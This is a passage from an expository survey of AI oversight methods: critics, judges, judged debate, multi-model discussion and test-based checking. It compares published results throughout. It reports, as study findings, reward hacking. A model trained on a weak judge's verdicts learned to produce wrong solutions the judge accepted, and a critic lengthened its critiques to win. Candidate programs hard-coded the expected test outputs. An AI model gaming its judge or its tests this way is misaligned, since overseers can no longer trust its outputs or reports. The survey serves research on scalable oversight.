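| The answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 30,600 |
| Speeches from both sides | 0.833 | 0.837 | 60,300 |

The larger judge scored 14 points higher than the smaller one when each worked alone, but almost no higher when each had a critique. Adding one critique raised the smaller judge's score by 18.5 points and the larger judge's by 4.6. The 4.6-point gain is perhaps the most relevant figure for a developer who already uses the best available model as the judge. It came from calling the same model a second time with a different prompt. A second opinion from the judge itself might have given some of the same benefit, but the study did not test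 that.

### Checking a critique or repeating it

One of the coding problems shows what a useful critique looks like. Given two numbers, n and s, a program must build a rooted tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, because the root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one. The program under review correctly rejected totals that were too large, but it rejected small totals only if they were below n.

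Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no problem, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it independently and traced n = 3 and s = 3, for which the program builds a tree with a total of 5. The judge only had to confirm one bound and follow one small example, without solving the problem.

In another case, the judge ignored a bug that the critic had correctly flagged. A program by gpt-oss-120B printed 4 for the input n = 0, where the correct output was 1. The critic identified that input, although it misreported what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0 that the program does not contain. It approved the program with a confidence of 0.99.

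Checking drops sharply for the two unsuccessful pairs, from 67% to 16% and from 61% to 25%. But Claude Opus labelled the sample of 51 to 89 verdicts behind each figure, and nobody checked its labels by hand. Sampling error is 10 to 13 points either way, too small to explain the drops.

The experiment can't show which of the two conditions matters more, because both held in three pairs and neither held in the other two. The three successful pairs also had the most capable models, so with only five pairs, general ability could explain the result as well as either condition. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on a small set of labelled examples before relying on a critic for a new kind of task.

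Critics' most common mistake was missing a fault. Wrong answers that the critic approved made up 7% to 20% of all answers, depending on the pair. In nearly all the cases reviewed, the critic had accepted the generator's framing of the problem and checked the answer only within it. Critics wrongly objected to 0.8% to 1.7% of answers on the puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on code. In one code example, the critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the generator pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. Running the program would have shown that it prints 3. An invented rule for a puzzle is harder to defend because the judge can check it against several worked examples.

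The judge can also invent faults. In one case, a generator and a critic both correctly considered a program sound, but the judge overruled them, claiming that a line would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just above it prevented that. The prompt had told the judge to find its own counterexample, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that this instruction encouraged it to make one up.

### One critique or a longer exchange

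In the control described earlier, a second model that defended its own answer did not work as well as a critic, so the gain came from the criticism and not just from adding a second model.

In the three successful pairs, judges that read only the first critique reached the same verdict as judges that read the full exchange on 94% to 99% of the questions, so the improvement did not come from a long argument either. For Qwen3.5-122B and its smaller judge, a single critique used about half as many tokens as the full exchange. It also used fewer tokens than the one-sided defence, and its macro-F1 was 15 points higher. With the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but the judge was no more accurate afterwards.

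In all these experiments, the judge gave a verdict on a single answer rather than choosing from a pool, and none included a majority vote. Fewer false endorsements should make choosing easier, but a judge that approves three conflicting answers still has to pick one, and a large pool gives the generator many chances to produce a wrong answer that neither the critic nor the judge catches.

### Choosing the best of many answers

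Arcadia Alignment tested that directly. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls and cost roughly $500 per question. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was correct. The solution's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

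The researchers wanted to know what happens as the generator's answers face stronger and stronger selection. They could have drawn n solutions again and again and kept the best-scoring one each time, but a formula gives the result exactly. Rank all N solutions by score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. If n solutions are drawn at random, with repeats allowed, the chance that the solution with rank r is the one selected is

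P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that all draws rank below it. The selection accuracy is the sum of P(r) over the correct solutions.

Suppose there are five solutions. The judge gives its highest score to a wrong but persuasive one, the next two scores to correct ones, and the lowest two to wrong ones. Then suppose that a critic exposes the flaw in the persuasive solution, which drops to third place:

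| Solutions drawn, n | Accuracy with the judge alone | Accuracy after the critique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 45% | 78% |
| 10 | 11% | 99% |

With the judge alone, choosing from a few candidates helps because it filters out the two worst solutions, but choosing from many lowers accuracy because nearly every draw then includes the persuasive wrong solution, which always gets the top score. This is over-optimization, in which the selected answers get higher scores from the judge while fewer of them are correct. Cobbe and colleagues saw the same pattern when they chose from more than 400 candidates.

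On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Arcadia Alignment found that as n rose from 1 to 20, the judge approved more of the selected programs but fewer of them worked. On puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, selection by the same judge raised accuracy by about 20 points. Relying on a judge's score alone can therefore raise or lower accuracy, and it is hard to tell which without an answer key.

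Adding a critic countered the problem on LiveCodeBench and on miniF2F, a set of theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. On both, the judge approved fewer of the selected answers, while the share of selected answers that were correct rose. Rebuttals by the generator raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles. On the Lean proofs, rebuttals led the judge to approve more of the selected answers and lowered accuracy.

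### Stronger critics and more critiques

The researchers next strengthened the critic in the same way as the generator. They applied the formula with the ranking reversed, as if the critic had written m critiques of each solution and submitted the one that lowered the solution's score the most. This made no measurable difference to accuracy, but the margins of error were wide, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

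Individual questions differed from the average. On five of the ten programming problems, the harshest critiques were better because they were more likely to contain a counterexample. In one problem, the task was to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every node of a tree, and the generator had guessed a formula that fitted the sample. In a weak critique, the critic tried a tree with a centre and two leaves, calculated an answer of 6, and found that the formula agreed. The judge gave the solution a score of 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 for the same tree and declared the formula wrong, and the score fell to zero.

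The correct value is 5. The first move reaches one leaf, and getting from there to the other takes four more moves on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails on this tree but wrong about the answer. The judge accepted it anyway, since it had to reply with one word and could not write out any reasoning. A critic that made the same mistake about a correct formula might have been just as convincing.

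On another programming problem, no critique contained a working counterexample. Choosing the harshest critique then meant choosing whichever sounded most damaging, and this lowered accuracy.

These results don't show that one critique is enough for choosing from a pool, because even the ordinary critic's score for each solution was an average over 50 critiques. In a follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post, one of the researchers separated the two effects and found that averaging over more critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest helped very little except on the programming problems with rebuttals. A system that can generate ten critiques of each candidate would probably do better to average the judge's scores across them than to show the judge only the harshest one.

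As a control, the researchers let the generator think for longer, with as many extra tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal together. Critics and rebuttals still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs. The method with critics used far more computation than this control, because the extra tokens matched only one critique and rebuttal, while each solution's score was averaged over dozens of such exchanges.

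In a second control, on LiveCodeBench, the researchers let the judge reason before answering and averaged eight attempts. This improved its choices without critiques, but the critiques still improved them more. The critiques came from Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than the judge, so this may be the same effect that Elasky and colleagues found with their weaker judges. The method needs token probabilities, which ruled out Sonnet as the judge.

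The main experiments covered only 28 questions, ten of them on programming, chosen because Sonnet 4.6 got them right between 5% and 60% of the time. A second set of 30 questions, drawn at random from those it got right only some of the time, showed the same general pattern. The main comparisons did not include a majority vote. Voting is hard with programs and proofs, but it would have been easy with the puzzle answers, which are grids that can be compared for an exact match.

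### A critic that compares the whole pool

RTLC does compare its critic with a vote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges which of two answers is correct, writing ten verdicts with reasoning for each pair. On the 350 JudgeBench pairs, a majority vote over the ten verdicts was right on 272 (77.7%), and the critic that read all ten was right on 275 (78.6%).

A lead of three pairs doesn't fit Morandi's statement that the critic was right on 18 of the 24 pairs where it disagreed with the vote, even after allowing for the critic's unreadable replies. The discrepancy affects whether chance could plausibly explain the critic's lead. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 only about 2% of the time. A lead of three or four pairs implies a split closer to 14 to 10, and chance would produce one at least that uneven more than half the time.

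A repeat on 100 of the pairs, with three random seeds, supports the smaller lead. The critic averaged 78.0% and the vote 77.4%, a difference of less than one pair. The critic seems to have done about as well as the vote and may have done slightly better. Its reply took only about 700 tokens, while each of the ten candidates took about 480. The fair comparison is therefore a vote over eleven or twelve candidates, which would probably have scored about the same as a vote over ten.

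The experiment better supports keeping the critic in a separate call. The model scored 70.4% when Morandi asked it to criticize its own reasoning before answering, all in one reply, and 74.0% when he used the same prompt without the self-criticism. A model that has reached a wrong answer tends to produce arguments for it, while a new call that is given ten attempts can compare alternatives.

Even so, the critic agreed with the vote on 326 of the 350 pairs, and it could not help where all ten candidates had made the same mistake. About a quarter of the 75 remaining errors were coding pairs in which one program hard-coded the expected outputs for the visible tests and every candidate missed this. Morandi suggests giving the critic tools, or adding a second critic told to argue for each minority answer before the final choice. Preliminary trials of the second idea gained one to two points on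 hard pairs.

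## Debate before a judge and discussion among models

Researchers use the word "debate" for two different procedures. In a judged debate, two models argue before a separate judge, usually for opposing answers, and the judge decides. In a group discussion, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and write new ones, and after one or more rounds a vote usually settles the final answer. Much of the literature calls this "multi-agent debate", although the models don't have to take sides. Evidence that one procedure helps is not evidence that the other does, because a judged debate helps if true arguments convince the judge more often than false ones, while a group discussion helps if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

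### Why a lie should be hard to defend

The case for judged debate is that a liar has to defend every part of a false claim, while the opponent needs to find only one part that fails. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are really 172. The judge cannot count them but can check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 97 and 75, so if hers add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong figure, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way. After ten halvings, Alice's false claim is about a single number, which the judge checks.

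In theory, debate lets a limited judge settle much harder problems. A judge that can only run quick checks on a single answer and its supporting evidence can settle problems in the class called NP. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class. PSPACE covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, a program identified handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal.

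The argument holds only if the dispute can be divided into smaller disputes, a debater can find the false part, and the judge can rule on the last step. Counting primes meets these conditions, but many questions do not. The theory also describes debaters that have trained against each other until neither can improve, whereas most experiments prompt ordinary models to debate.

### When the judge cannot see the evidence

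Early positive results came from tests in which the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for different answers, one correct and one wrong but tempting. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which software checked against the story. In the one-sided version, the judge could question a single model, which the researchers assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time.

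| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One-sided defence | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate when two models debated, but less accurate when a single model defended an answer unopposed. In debates, persuasive skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent, as the theory predicts.

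When two debaters have read a story that the judge cannot see, their debate gives the judge passages from the story as well as arguments. A model judge scored 76% through debate and 92.5% when it could read the whole story. A judge choosing among a model's answers to a mathematics problem can usually see everything the generator saw, so debaters have no hidden passages to reveal.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the benefit survives without this advantage. They used nine sets of two-choice questions, some with a hidden article and others, in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, with nothing hidden. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and it and three weaker models judged. Debate beat one-sided defence on every type of task, but the comparison with a judge answering alone was less favourable. These are the results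 for the text questions with nothing hidden:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that one-sided defence was probably an easy baseline to beat, because its defender argued for the wrong answer half the time. They also separately analysed the cases in which a speaker was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. In these cases, judges believed a one-sided defender about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With debate, they rejected many more of the wrong choices but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones. These effects roughly cancelled out on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, so overall accuracy was about the same.

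Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason before deciding either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' weaker reasoning distracted them from the debaters' better arguments. They also suggest that training prepares models much more for answering questions than for judging debates, so a judge trained for the task might do better.

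### When both debaters are wrong

By February 2026 the models were much stronger, but the results were no better. Elasky and Nakasako let each model defend the answer it had written itself, so no model had to argue for an answer it had judged wrong. The judge could rule that both answers were right or that both were wrong. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini's debates, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B's, on repaired programming tasks from BigCodeBench and on ARC-AGI puzzles. They also varied the number of answers under debate (one or two) and whether each speaker used its first speech or the best of four, for a total of sixteen conditions.

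Debate did worse than one-sided defence in eleven of the sixteen comparisons, the same in four and better in one. Judges given only the answers nearly always did at least as well as those also given the arguments, so any improvement over a judge working alone came from access to a stronger model's answers, not from the arguments.

The clearest failure came when two GPT-5-mini debaters had each written a program. In the one-sided version, each debater defended its own program without replying to the other.

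| What the judge read | Incorrect programs endorsed | Correct verdicts when both programs were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The two programs | 30% | – |
| The programs and two separate defences | 39% | 62% |
| The programs and a debate | 90% | 11% |

Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that two confident speakers who answer each other's objections give the impression that at least one of them must be right. Separate defences don't give this impression, so the judge keeps more of its initial doubt. Separate defences changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge reached from the programs alone, while debate changed 21%. Of the verdicts that debate changed, 76% changed for the worse, so out of every 100 verdicts, debate made about 16 worse and improved at most 5.

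The figures of 11% and 62% apply only to this condition. Both programs were correct in 82% of its rounds, so both were wrong in at most 18%. No judge can select a correct answer when both are wrong, but a judge that recognises this can ask for more candidates or decline to answer. In training, the mistake would reward two wrong answers at once.

Debate beat one-sided defence only on the puzzles, when the GPT-5-mini speakers used the best of four speeches and the judge ruled on a single answer. Choosing among speeches raised accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% under debate but lowered it from 78.0% to 75.0% under one-sided defence. Better speeches mainly helped the judge reject wrong answers. But on the programming tasks with a single answer, choosing among speeches favoured one-sided defence by about two points. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that training the debaters might have a similar effect,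 but call this speculative.

### What changed in the later study

In their later experiments, described in the previous section, Elasky and colleagues kept only the format with one answer and one critic. They explain that they dropped debates between two authors because the judge scored each author only on its own answer, so neither had an incentive to engage with the other.

The change of format cannot fully explain the later improvement, because the single-answer format that later succeeded had five losses, two ties and one win in February. Debates between two authors accounted for the other six losses and two ties. The switch from accuracy to macro-F1 cannot fully explain the improvement either, since plain accuracy also rose in the successful pairs. The later study's more capable critics and judges are a more likely cause, although the tasks also changed.

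In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three sets of olympiad-level mathematics problems and reported that debate now beat one-sided defence in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. The macro-F1 scores for mathematics show why the choice of baseline matters:

| Generator and critic | Judge | Answer only | One-sided defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
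| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In all three rows, the judge did worse after hearing the author defend the answer than after seeing the answer alone. For gpt-oss, debate beat one-sided defence by more than six points but did no better than showing the judge the answer alone, so the gain came from avoiding the harm done by a one-sided defence. In the other four cases where debate beat one-sided defence, it also beat showing the answer alone, by about 5 points for the larger Qwen pair on mathematics and by 15 to 19 points on the code and puzzles.

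The critic was allowed to agree with the answer, so these gains are better evidence for adding a critic than for debate as Irving and colleagues described it.

### Human judges and trained debaters

People may benefit from debate more than models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether mirror life raises safety concerns. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers balanced the judges so that about half started with a correct belief about the general topic.

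Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a one-sided defence, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right beforehand and 53 afterwards. If the group was that size, debate improved their judgments, but their final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing between the two statements. A weighted vote among several human judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards.

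Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. These models already got most of the answers right, so there were fewer mistakes for debate to correct and more chances for it to mislead them.

Another defence of debate is that its main purpose is training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind used verdicts from a weaker judge model to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems. When the judge saw only solutions, the Gemini model learned to produce wrong ones that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. When the researchers trained a critic alongside it, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and did not decline in the same way. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%.

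The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words to get this result. Without the limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Debate can therefore improve training even if it isn't a good way to choose among finished answers, but only if neither side finds an easier way to win than being right.

### Group discussion compared with a vote

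A group discussion usually begins with the same independent answers as a majority vote, and it often ends with a vote too. Researchers can therefore measure what the discussion adds by comparing the votes before and after it. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. They tried three arrangements: every copy read all the others' answers, each read only some of them, or a central copy combined the answers. Each discussion lasted two, three or five rounds.

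| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote over five replies, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best discussion without a central copy | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Best discussion with a central copy | 66.7% | 60.9% |

The comparison favors discussion, because the table shows the best arrangement and length, chosen after the results were known. Discussion also takes more computation, since with two rounds the five copies write fifteen replies, three times as many as the vote uses.

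The results varied between tasks. For Qwen, voting's whole advantage came from two mathematics tests. Voting scored 99% on simple arithmetic, compared with 76% for the best discussion, and 94.0% on GSM8K, compared with 88.7%. On the other five benchmarks, the discussion averaged about a point more than voting. For Llama, voting was ahead on those five as well. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, was tested on two benchmarks and scored almost the same with voting as with the best discussion.

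### Why discussion may leave expected correctness unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of how an agent, meaning one participant in the discussion, changes its mind. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every time it heard that answer. Suppose the weights add up to S and the agent's belief in the correct answer is p. If it hears n answers, of which c are correct, its new belief is

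p′ = (Sp + c) / (S + n).

If the agents it hears are right with average probability q, then c is nq on average, and the expected new belief is

E[p′] = (Sp + nq) / (S + n).

When q = p, this equals p. For example, an agent with weights of 6 for the correct answer and 4 for a wrong one has a belief of 0.6. If it then receives five answers, each with a 60% chance of being correct, three will be correct on average, and its belief becomes 9/15, which is still 0.6. The belief rises to 11/15, or 0.73, if all five are correct and falls to 6/15, or 0.40, if none are. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value.

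The result describes each agent's belief. Even when it holds, discussion can lower the accuracy of the final vote. In the earlier voting example, five independent agents that were each right 60% of the time produced a correct majority 68% of the time. If they talk until all of them adopt the answer of one agent picked at random, each is still right 60% of the time, but the group's accuracy also falls to 60% because the answers are no longer independent. This loss of independence may be why Qwen's arithmetic score fell so far below the vote's.

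The proof assumes that the average belief an agent hears equals its own, which is reasonable for copies of one model. If the others know more, q is greater than p and the agent improves, and if they know less, it gets worse. The proof also assumes that agents only count answers and ignore the reasoning behind them. Supporters of discussion would reject this second assumption, because they hope a correct argument persuades more than an incorrect one. The theorem therefore shows that discussion among similar agents can improve answers only through the quality of the arguments.

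Choi and colleagues tested whether arguments have this effect. The average accuracy of their five agents stayed almost flat from round to round, as if the agents were only counting answers. Accuracy rose above 82% when the researchers used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers. Because an answer key isn't available in practice, they also tried using the majority answer as a guide, for example by having agents keep any answer that matched it. With two rounds in which every agent read all the others' responses, this raised Qwen's accuracy from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below that of a vote without discussion.

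### Popular errors and the cost of reading

Ji and colleagues found a small gain from discussion in the medical experiment mentioned earlier. In their committee, five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash read one another's answers, labelled by author. In a second arrangement, called an evidence board, the copies read a shared list of arguments without author labels.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to one answer |
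|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.9% | 1.0 |
| Vote over five | 41.1% | 5.0 |
| Evidence board | 41.9% | 6.1 |
| Committee | 42.2% | 10.7 |

The committee beat the vote by 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.9), a lead that is unlikely to be chance. The evidence board did nearly as well as the committee using far fewer resources, but the interval for its lead over the vote just included zero.

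For all the methods with several answers, accuracy was 13 to 14 points below the oracle ceiling. When the most common first answer was wrong and a less common one was right, the committee reported the most common answer 73% of the time, and the evidence board did so 60% of the time. This suggests that hiding who said what weakens the majority's influence, but it did not make the board more accurate overall.

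Ji and colleagues separately tested four ways to connect five agents, and more than 90% of discussions reached agreement after one round. Forcing the discussions to continue for six rounds did not consistently improve results, and it used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single answer.

Part of any improvement may come from giving models another chance to revise their answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) ran ten copies of a small model for three rounds under three conditions to separate this effect from that of discussion. In the first, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and shortened reasoning. In the second, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems. In the third, each copy saw only its own previous answer. All three conditions ended with a vote over ten answers.

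| Benchmark | Model | Discussion | Reasoning on unrelated problems | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic) | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard (science, logic and accounting) | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

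In every row, copies that revised alone did better than copies in a discussion, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. In five of the six rows, even reasoning about unrelated problems helped more than reasoning about the actual problem. The unrelated texts were coherent worked solutions, so they may have taught the models useful arithmetic or formatting.

For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, discussion led agents to abandon 12.9% of their correct answers and fix 18.9% of their wrong ones. If about 60% of the answers are correct to begin with, the agents lose 7.7 correct answers and gain 7.6 for every 100 questions, so accuracy stays almost the same, much as Choi and colleagues' model predicts. Bertalanič and Fortuna, however, describe the result as a net benefit for the individual agents. Agents in the discussion also agreed with one another more often than agents that revised alone,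 a tendency that a later section examines.

This experiment may understate what discussion can do. Each agent saw at most about 140 tokens of another agent's reasoning, a limit that may have cut off the part that mattered. The result of 60.7% against 66.7% also comes from only 100 questions, each run three times. The reported margins of error match those for 300 separate questions, so they are too small.

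The discussion for that comparison used 17,401 tokens per question, while revising alone used 6,170. Nearly all the extra tokens were text that the agents read, and they wrote slightly less than when revising alone. Companies usually charge less for text that a model reads than for text it writes, so the price difference would be smaller than the token difference, but the discussion would still have cost more and was less accurate.

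### Different models, filtered messages and selective use

Most of these experiments used copies of one model, which tend to share the same knowledge and mistakes. Different models can gain more from discussion. The formula above suggests that such discussion should improve weaker models, but that it should also make stronger ones worse unless good arguments have more influence than bad ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna cite earlier work by Wynn and colleagues in which discussion lowered accuracy over time even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones.

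Carro and colleagues had panels of model judges discuss a debate they had read. In panels of similar judges, a correct minority yielded to the majority more often than a wrong minority did, even when the correct minority was more confident. The result was more encouraging in diverse panels, where wrong minorities yielded more often than correct ones. Still, no form of group judging significantly improved the models' accuracy.

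Giving copies of one model different roles had mixed effects. When Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen2.5-7B to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, the best discussion scored 84.2% on medical questions and a vote scored 82.4%. With a similar set of roles on GSM8K, the vote scored higher, 93.7% to 89.0%.

Another approach controls which messages the agents read. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model call after each round to select the answers that disagree most with one another and with the majority, and passes them on verbatim. If three agents answer A, A and B, the two that answered A see only B in the next round, while the agent that answered B sees all the answers. Each agent also receives the previous round's winning answer and a measure of how confident each agent was in its answer.

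| Model | Vote | Ordinary discussion | Filtered discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

Filtered discussion beat the vote for all four models, by 1.1 to 5.9 points on average across six benchmarks. This is the best evidence here that discussion among copies of one model can help, and it fits the finding that ordinary discussion suppresses correct minority answers. But the filter selects answers that disagree, whether or not they are correct, so it also draws more attention to wrong minority answers. The vote needs only the first round of replies, while Nguyen and colleagues also run further rounds and the filter, so a fairer comparison would use that extra computation for more votes.

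Discussion could also be reserved for questions on which the first answers disagree. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested this on 300 questions that require combining several facts. They first collected three replies to each question and took a vote. They started a debate only if all three replies differed. Two agents then criticised and revised their answers before a moderator chose one. This procedure combines features of discussion among models and debate before a judge.

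| Model | Vote on every question | Debate on every question | Debate only when all three replies differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 43.7% | 45.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 47.0% | 50.7% |

Selective debate was the most accurate of the three methods for both models, and it ran on only 25% to 31% of the questions. It beat the next best method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but either lead could be due to chance.

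The results for Llama show where debate did its good and its harm:

| First three replies | Questions | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agreed | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differed | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate is unlikely to do harm on questions where replies disagree, but selecting only those questions misses many on which debate would help. Hu and colleagues report that 66% of helpful debates followed a unanimous wrong vote, but their counts give 17 of 47, or 36%. The share reaches 66% only if questions on which two replies agreed are included. Either way, debating only when there is complete disagreement misses about two-thirds of the questions that debate would have corrected.

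The 16 corrections may also have a simpler explanation, which is that almost any further work on those questions might have helped. When three replies all differ, no answer has a majority, so the "vote" is just a single reply, which was right only 16% of the time for Llama. Hu and colleagues gave every method the same upper limit of 960 generated tokens per question, but debate typically used 422 to 518 and the vote only 26 to 117. With the tokens used by one debate, the system could have drawn at least ten more replies to the same question and counted the votes again.

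## Checking candidates with code, search and formal tools

A critic that traces a program without running it can skip a line, as in one case described earlier, and a second critic may skip the same line. Running the program shows what it prints, regardless of how a model reads the code.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of evidence that a judge may lack. One is the state of something outside the text, such as a program's output or a file that an AI agent was supposed to change. The other is a fact, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. Code execution and search were the most common tools among the 34 tool-using judges the survey examined in detail.

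Even with these tools, a model usually decides what to check and how to interpret the result. You et al. warn that it may check the wrong claim, find weak evidence or misread a tool's output, and that its verdict may then look better supported than it is.

### Running programs on generated tests

If a programming problem comes without enough tests, a model can write more:

1. The model reads the problem and writes several inputs, with the output it expects for each.
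2. Software runs every candidate program on every input.
3. Software compares the outputs with the expected ones and counts how many tests each program passes.
4. The system selects the program that passes the most tests, or gives the results to a judge.

The outputs in step 2 are outside evidence, but a model still writes the expected outputs in step 1 and can get them wrong. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, or "none" if the list has fewer than two distinct numbers. Program A is correct. Program B doesn't remove duplicates. Program C removes them but, if only one number is left, returns that number instead of "none". A model writes four tests and gets one wrong. For the list 7, 7, it gives the expected output as 7 instead of "none".

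| Input | Expected output | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 (fails) | 4 |
| 9, 2, 9, 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 (fails) | 5 |
| 7, 7 | 7 (wrong) | none (fails) | 7 | 7 |
| Tests passed | | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The system selects C, which is wrong. With the correct expected output, A would have passed four tests, C three and B one. The faulty test put C ahead because C contains the same misunderstanding. If the model had expected 0 instead of 7, all three programs would have failed that test, and A and C would have tied.

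Rejecting every program that fails a test is riskier than choosing the one that passes the most tests. If each test's expected output has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a correct program passes ten out of ten tests only 60% of the time and twenty out of twenty only 36%.

A system can also look for inputs on which the candidates disagree, without specifying the expected outputs. In this example, A gives a different output from the other two for the list 7, 7. A vote among the programs would favour the wrong output, but a judge now only has to decide whether that list should give 7 or "none", which it can do by rereading the task.

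A model that runs tests can also misread the results. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used an OpenAI service in which a model can write tests, run code several times and draw a conclusion. The final judge saw only the conclusion, so if the model blamed a candidate for a bug in the test it had written, the judge could not catch the mistake by checking the raw output.

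### Recomputing arithmetic and searching for facts

To check a candidate's arithmetic, a model turns the calculations into code, which software runs. This catches slips such as 17 × 24 = 398 (the correct product is 408), but not a calculation that answers the wrong question. In the cable example described earlier, the incorrect solution's arithmetic is sound, but it includes the charge for one discounted service instead of two. To find this mistake, the checker has to set up the problem again from the text, and it may misread the text in the same way.

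To check factual claims, Findeis and colleagues adapted an earlier system called SAFE. A model splits an answer into single claims and rewrites each to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name. It then searches the web for each claim and decides whether the results support it.

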